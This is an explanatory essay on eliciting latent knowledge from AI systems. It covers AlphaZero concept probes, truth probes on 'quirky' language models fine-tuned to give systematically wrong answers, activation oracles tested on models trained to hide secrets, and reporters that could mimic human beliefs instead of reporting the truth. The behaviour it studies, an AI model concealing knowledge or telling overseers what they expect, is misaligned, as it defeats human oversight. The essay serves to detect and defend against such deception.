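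McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Early in training, the evaluation mostly followed material, the value of the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important much later. A human beginner might learn these ideas in the same order, although AlphaZero's choice of openings didn't simply repeat the history of human play.

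This is strong evidence against the claim that networks get human concepts only from human data, and some evidence against the claim that superhuman systems must abandon them. But AlphaZero is superhuman only when its network is combined with a search that examines many possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, and some of the program's advantage over people comes from the search, which needn't involve new concepts.

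Chess also makes human concepts unusually easy to find. AlphaZero's input has a separate grid for each type of piece, so the network didn't have to learn to identify a bishop. The SmartVault's predictor gets pixels, and nothing in them labels the diamond. Everything on a chessboard is also visible, so these probes can't show whether a network would keep track of a hidden object in a form people can read.

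The probes show that a concept correlates with the activations, but McGrath and colleagues warn that they don't show whether the network uses it. The positions also came from human games, where we might expect human concepts to work best. A search over plans in the SmartVault could lead to situations unlike any that people have produced.

### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, which the probes might have missed. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

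For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with several worse lines. They assumed that a concept explained the preference, and that a direction *v* in the network's activations represented it. If *z⁺* is the network's activation vector at some step of the preferred line, and *z⁻* the vector at the same step of a worse line, then *v* has to satisfy:

*v* · *z⁺* ≥ *v* · *z⁻*

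Among the directions that satisfied the inequality at every step, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

The researchers first tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. On new examples, the inequality held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and about 92% for a standard set of strategic ideas, but only about 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a concept's direction inside the network also made AlphaZero's moves fit that concept better. This causal effect partly addresses McGrath and colleagues' warning about correlation.

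Many of the directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions involving the concept, and trained it on examples. They discarded the concept if the earlier version's choices in other such positions didn't improve enough, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded any concept that they could describe just as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's own games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

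To check whether AlphaZero's games contained anything new, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. At one late layer, the activations varied in 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. The raw positions showed no such difference. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. But the test compared one network's representations of two sets of games, not AlphaZero's concepts with people's, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in human play.

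Finally, Schut and colleagues showed the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so that it can regroup its pieces on the other side.

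Each part of that plan is familiar. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero often combines ordinary chess concepts in ways that break traditional principles, and they suspect that people have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions. This looks much more like adding to human knowledge than replacing it, which is roughly what Olah hoped to find in AlphaGo Zero. In his review of Olah's views, Filan noted that strong Go programs had changed how people play, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one.

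However, the filters make this result less reassuring, because a concept could reach the grandmasters only if a single direction represented it and another network could learn it from examples. The study therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but not what fraction of them. The 97.6% of candidates that were filtered out were not necessarily alien, since Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be known ideas or patterns that applied to only one position.

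The grandmasters also learned from examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words. These four top players could work out the idea by looking at AlphaZero's moves. The SmartVault's owner lacks that skill. He also has no correct answers to learn from, while the grandmasters had AlphaZero's moves.

In the same study, the student network needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken it between 10,000 and 100,000 passes of self-play. Passing on a concept may therefore take much less work than discovering it, which is encouraging for a builder who wants AI assistants to teach people. But the student was an earlier version of its teacher, and it learned to copy moves. The experiment didn't measure how much work it takes to produce an explanation that a person can follow, which is the concern in ARC's protein example.

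### What proofs and written reasoning can reveal

A model's written output doesn't establish that its concepts are ordinary. Suppose a model uses ordinary definitions to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove. A proof assistant can check every step by computer and confirm that the conclusion follows, but the proof would pass this check however the model had found it. Similarly, AlphaZero's queen move is easy to write down in standard notation, but Schut and colleagues still had to look inside the network for the idea behind it.

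Strange output isn't good evidence of a strange ontology. A computer can prove a theorem by checking a million cases, and people may find the whole proof baffling even though a student would understand each case. So superhuman results in mathematics show that a system can do something we can't, but not whether it used new concepts, used old ones in a new way, or just did more work.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be useful for supervision, because a model may reveal a plan in it. But the network can compute each word using representations that never appear in the text. A human simulator would also write readable explanations, because it predicts what a human would say. Christiano and colleagues expected that if models became less comprehensible as they surpassed people, it would be increasingly unclear whether their words explained their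 own beliefs or only made this kind of prediction.

If a model's written reasoning became harder to follow, its overseers would lose a way of catching its mistakes or deception, but they couldn't conclude that it had moved to an alien ontology. Training that rewards short, correct answers might favour abbreviations for familiar ideas, like a doctor's notes that only her colleagues can read. The model might also reason more without writing it down, using the same concepts as before.

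## Which weaker assumptions could replace it, and how could each fail?

A developer who drops the worst-case assumption still has to assume something about the predictor. The mildest of the three readings of the worst case covers only the predictors that training on human data is likely to produce, but even that reading doesn't provide a way to find out what such a predictor knows. People have proposed at least four weaker assumptions that would.

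### A simple pattern for truth

One weaker assumption is that the relevant human concept is a simple function of the predictor's activations. Specifically, at some layer with activations *h*, there is a list of weights *w* and a number *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, whenever the truth of the statement is part of the predictor's latent knowledge. This is demanding because the same *w* and *b* have to work on questions that people can't answer.

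The method that relies on this assumption is a probe like those McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, but trained to recognise truth. Researchers collect statements they can label themselves, run the model on each one and record *h*. The probe turns the weighted sum into a probability that the statement is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

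loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the probe gives a true statement a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01. If it gives 1%, the loss is about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A small penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorise its training examples.

The best-known test of whether such probes work beyond their training examples comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. When checking sums, for example, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 48 = 81 true and 23 + 48 = 71 false. The researchers made 96 quirky models by fine-tuning each of eight base models, with 410 million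 to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions.

In their hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same. A probe could therefore learn to predict either one, much as training on easy cases can produce either the direct translator or the human simulator.

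They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's knowledge the probe had recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, which set the floor. A probe trained and tested with Alice's prompts scored 0.87, which set the ceiling. The best method, which compared the model's activations after the answer "true" with those after "false", scored 0.79 and recovered about 75% of the gap. Without the jump from easy questions to hard ones, the best method recovered 89%.

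Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's own prompts, which the owner of the SmartVault couldn't do. It scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. So almost all of the model's knowledge was present in a simple form even while it was giving Bob's wrong answers, and most of the shortfall came from having to train the probe on examples from elsewhere. This result supports the assumption more than it supports the method.

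A probe can find the wrong pattern in several ways. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Choosing the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar examples as it did at its best layer avoided much of this. Varying the wording of the questions also made the probes less effective. For one 7-billion-parameter model, using at least ten different templates lowered the average gap recovered from 63% to 41%, although ending every prompt with the same question raised it to 61%.

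A probe that needed no labels would help. Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, which is how people hoped to use it.

Probes for other concepts show that a probe can seem to detect a concept while relying on a shortcut. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests probes of writers' language proficiency. On new essays from the collections used for training, the probes' average agreement with human graders was 0.587, where 1 is perfect. On other collections it fell to 0.379, apparently because the probes relied on the writer's language and topic.

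Follow-up work on hidden knowledge has been mixed. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They found the word both by prompting the model and by looking inside the network. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, report an average accuracy of 84.7% on three benchmarks, one of them based on the quirky models. This is weak evidence, because their results for individual models average about 83.4%, not 84.7%, and their procedure takes the correct answer as an input, so it couldn't elicit an answer that nobody already has.

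Better probes wouldn't remove one limitation of the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to score the probes, and they had fine-tuned every model to give Alice the right answers. A predictor that has only forecast footage has had no such training, and it may have no single pattern for "true".

### Training a translator

A weaker assumption allows the translation to be complicated. It requires only that a network of practical size can learn the translation from cases people understand, and that the learned translation still holds in other cases.

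Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. If *v* is an activation vector from the target model and *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, the researchers replace *h* with:

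*h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

This adds the direction of *v* at a strength that suits the oracle. The oracle then answers in ordinary words.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. The rest involved predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from, a task that needs no human labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the method easily meets ARC's requirement of little extra compute.

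Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. None of the oracles had seen activations from a fine-tuned model. On models that hint at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The secrets weren't in the text, so a human simulator that only read the conversation should have failed these tests. The oracles were therefore reading at least some of the models' latent knowledge.

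However, the oracles missed a lot. In another test, the researchers taught models the favourite foods, sports and so on of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. With three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, although the models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The models did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no, so they may have stored the facts in a form they could use for only some kinds of question. Simple prompting also remained competitive, and the best text-only method beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

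A wrong answer from an oracle can look like a right one. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), some results are consistent with such systems answering from their own general knowledge instead of the activations. Fine-tuning an oracle can also give it a blind spot for a particular concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words.

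Natural language autoencoders, a design by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, come with a check that doesn't need known answers. One network, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector *z* in English. A second, the reconstructor, has to recover the vector from the description alone. If *ẑ* is its attempt, then *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the verbalizer's reward as:

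reward = −2 × (1 − cos(*z*, *ẑ*))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a perfect reconstruction scores zero and anything worse gets a negative score. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) observes that this can be used to assess how much of the original state the words retain.

Descriptions of a model's activations can contain knowledge that the model doesn't state. One test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify attributes such as the writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of a few of its own activations while it read the text. Across 32 phrasings of the request, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions.

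But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. A false sentence earns full reward if it reliably leads the reconstructor to the right vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title. It also says that both networks are first trained on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, so they start by learning what a reader would say.

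The reward also changes little when a description omits a small feature. Suppose the fact that the diamond is missing makes up 0.1% of the squared length of *z*. A description that leaves out this fact but captures everything else loses only about 0.001 in reward, whereas one that leads to an unrelated vector loses 2. Training might never correct such a small omission, even if the omitted fact is the only one the owner wants.

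*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to avoid using an outside translator by training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. This may give the reporter better access to that knowledge, but people still have to supply the examples of honest reporting.

### Keeping the ontology familiar

Developers might prevent a strange ontology from forming instead of translating it. This assumes that some practical change to training keeps the predictor's concepts close enough to ours for us to understand, however capable the predictor becomes.

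One method uses human judgments of similarity. People look at three pictures and pick the odd one out. If *s*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of the network's vectors for *a* and *b*, a standard model of the choice is:

*P*(*c* is the odd one out) = e^*s*(*a*,*b*) / (e^*s*(*a*,*b*) + e^*s*(*a*,*c*) + e^*s*(*b*,*c*))

Researchers then adjust the network so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. When Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this on vision models in 2023, a simple version disrupted the fine detail of the representations and made the networks worse at other tasks. A version that changed the broad arrangement of the representations but preserved the detail improved learning from few examples. So human-like structure can help or harm performance, at least in image recognition.

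The quirky models provide a more modest hint that training choices affect how easily people can read a network. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned some models by changing all the weights and others by adding a small set of new ones. The best probe recovered 69% of the gap in the first group and 76% in the second, and the ceiling was nearly the same for both. But both groups started from the same pretrained models, so this is weak evidence about whether training could keep a much stronger predictor readable.

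ARC objects that the constraint may reduce performance too much, as it told a reader who suggested rewarding a human-compatible ontology. In another reply, ARC explained why it would rather make the reporter more expensive than change the predictor. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's cost. A developer might accept that increase, but no amount spent on the reporter makes up for a worse predictor.

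Christiano also worried that rewarding a network simply for containing things researchers found interesting would produce neurons designed to look interesting. The rewarded neurons would have to be connected to the computation that makes the forecasts, and nobody had a good definition of the right connection. He thought a builder would ultimately have to show that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs as well.

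Similarity judgments have another problem in the SmartVault, because a person who compares photographs of the real diamond and a perfect fake will call them identical. Training a predictor to agree could make its representations of the two more alike, which would remove or hide the distinction the owner needs. Any method that makes a network more like us can do the same to other distinctions that we miss.

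### Leaving the strong models to weaker ones

The remaining assumption is that, even if very capable systems become unreadable, systems weak enough for people to oversee will be able to solve the problem, or make the world safe in some other way, before anyone has to rely on the unreadable ones.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this view to some people who are optimistic about alignment. Developers would train the weaker systems with debate or with recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AIs. Interpretability might reduce the risk that one of these systems was only pretending to cooperate. Even these optimists expect that eliciting latent knowledge will eventually be necessary. Christiano and colleagues say nobody they had spoken to would be content to leave the problem unsolved while AIs built factories whose purpose people couldn't determine.

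The evidence so far is indirect. In the quirky-model result, probes trained on labels for easy questions were useful on hard ones, so evaluators who know less than a model may still be able to supervise it to some extent. But Karvonen and colleagues built each oracle from a copy of its target, and they cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. If that holds generally, a trusted but weaker model would be at a disadvantage in reading a stronger one.

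The plan could also fail because abilities develop unevenly. A system might be good enough at engineering to be dangerous before it is good enough at alignment research to help. Christiano and colleagues give this as a reason to do more of the research in advance, since people would then understand the task better when they delegated it.

Breaking a job into pieces doesn't help if one of the pieces is opaque. Suppose a team of modest assistants designs a drug, and a person can check every step except one, which calls a large network trained only to predict which molecules work. The team depends on knowledge that none of its members can inspect. Christiano and colleagues think research on eliciting latent knowledge could at least show when it is unsafe to solve a subtask this way.

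### When a reporter makes things up

Some people hope to avoid these difficulties with mechanistic interpretability. If researchers found the neuron that represents the diamond's location, they could look at it directly. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would work, but add that ordinary training with a preference for simple reporters would probably find the same neuron. They see the two approaches as closely related, because researchers using either one must work out how complex an interpretation needs to be and how to decide which interpretation is right.

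In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's activations. In the worst cases, the reporter needs a translation more complex than the predictor itself, and a reporter that large can essentially "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for.

For example, suppose a model's activations record the digits of "23 + 48 = 71", but the model has never worked out whether the sum is correct. A small probe couldn't tell from the activations whether it is, but a large reporter could learn to add the numbers itself, and it would pass every test. The researchers might then mistake the reporter's answer for the model's belief. In the SmartVault, a large reporter could similarly become the human simulator.

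To catch such a reporter, evaluators could check whether interpretations of different parts of the network fit together, and prefer those that seem less invented. But Christiano and colleagues point out that if anyone could define these checks completely, they would have a plausible solution to the original problem. Without a definition, nobody knows whether checks that work on today's models will work on stronger ones. Relaxing the first assumption into the second therefore gives a translator more freedom both to find the truth and to invent it.

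### Using several methods at once

Christiano and colleagues say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, rather than rely on one assumption. They would treat a plan as suspect if any reporter warned of tampering. Some reporters would learn from a small amount of extremely careful data, and others from examples chosen to be hard for a human simulator. They would use debate and similar techniques to help the labellers understand as much as possible.

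They trust a lone warning because a reporter that goes wrong will probably say what a person would believe. If most reporters report that a plan is safe and one reports a theft that no person would have noticed, the lone reporter is more likely to be right. This reasoning fails if developers train any reporter to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

The combination helps less if the reporters fail together, as Pope's models that check one another might. If ten reporters each missed 30% of bad plans independently, all ten would miss the same plan only about 6 times in a million, but a shared assumption could make that far more common. Mallen and colleagues likewise say that a method no more accurate than existing sources can be useful if it makes different mistakes. The combination also produces more false alarms. If each reporter wrongly rejects 1% of good plans, ten independent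 reporters would together reject nearly 10%.

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a combination like this would cope with ontology mismatch in practice. But they expected that, without more research, the methods would almost certainly break down for large models containing learned optimizers, which are processes inside the network that themselves search for ways to achieve something.

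### What would give warning?

Christiano and colleagues argue that knowing where a method could fail tells people what to measure, even if nobody finds a worst-case solution. Researchers have already made some of these measurements:

| Sign of trouble | Assumption in doubt | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Probes recover less hidden knowledge from more capable models | A simple pattern exists | Mallen and colleagues found the opposite trend in models of up to 12 billion parameters |
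| Larger models need more complex probes for the same accuracy | A simple pattern exists | Apparently no trend yet; Mallen and colleagues tested only linear probes |
| Oracles fall further behind what models can say when asked | People can train a translator | Karvonen and colleagues tested four models, but not a series of sizes |
| A translator stops working after the model changes | People can train a translator | *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found little loss after light fine-tuning |
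| Keeping concepts familiar costs more performance as models grow | Training can keep the ontology close | Apparently no trend yet |
| Weaker models get worse at reading stronger ones as the gap widens | Weaker models are enough | Apparently no trend yet |

The existing trends are mostly reassuring. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes for grammatical correctness carry over well from one kind of grammatical error to another, especially in larger models. The probes for language mastery also tended to become more accurate as models grew, even though they transferred poorly. But neither kind of probe tests for truth, and the models in the quirky experiments were small even for 2023. If Olah's curve is right, concepts become clearer as models approach human level and stranger only afterwards, so both sides would expect probes to improve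 as small models grow.

Probe complexity is probably the most useful of the missing measurements. For each model in a family, researchers could train probes of increasing size and record the smallest one that nearly matches the best accuracy on facts the model demonstrably uses. If that size stayed constant while the models became a thousand times larger, a penalty on complexity would have a good chance of selecting the direct translator. If it grew steadily, the models would be moving toward ARC's counterexample. Researchers would need controls like the addition example to check that the larger probes weren't computing the answers themselves.

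A falling score would also be ambiguous. The model might have lost the human concept, might never have learned the fact, or might store it so that only certain questions retrieve it, as the models with the 100 fictional people seemed to. Researchers can tell these cases apart only with independent evidence of what the model knows, such as forecasts it couldn't have made without knowing the fact.

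A more direct test would deliberately give the labellers false beliefs. One team could stage thefts in a real room and keep them secret from a second team, which labels the footage and trains a reporter. The first team would then check whether the reporter describes what happened or what the second team believed. The quirky models are a small version of this test, with Bob's rule in place of the labellers' mistakes. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether reporters were starting to describe what the labellers believed instead of what happened, but only for deceptions that the first team was able to stage.
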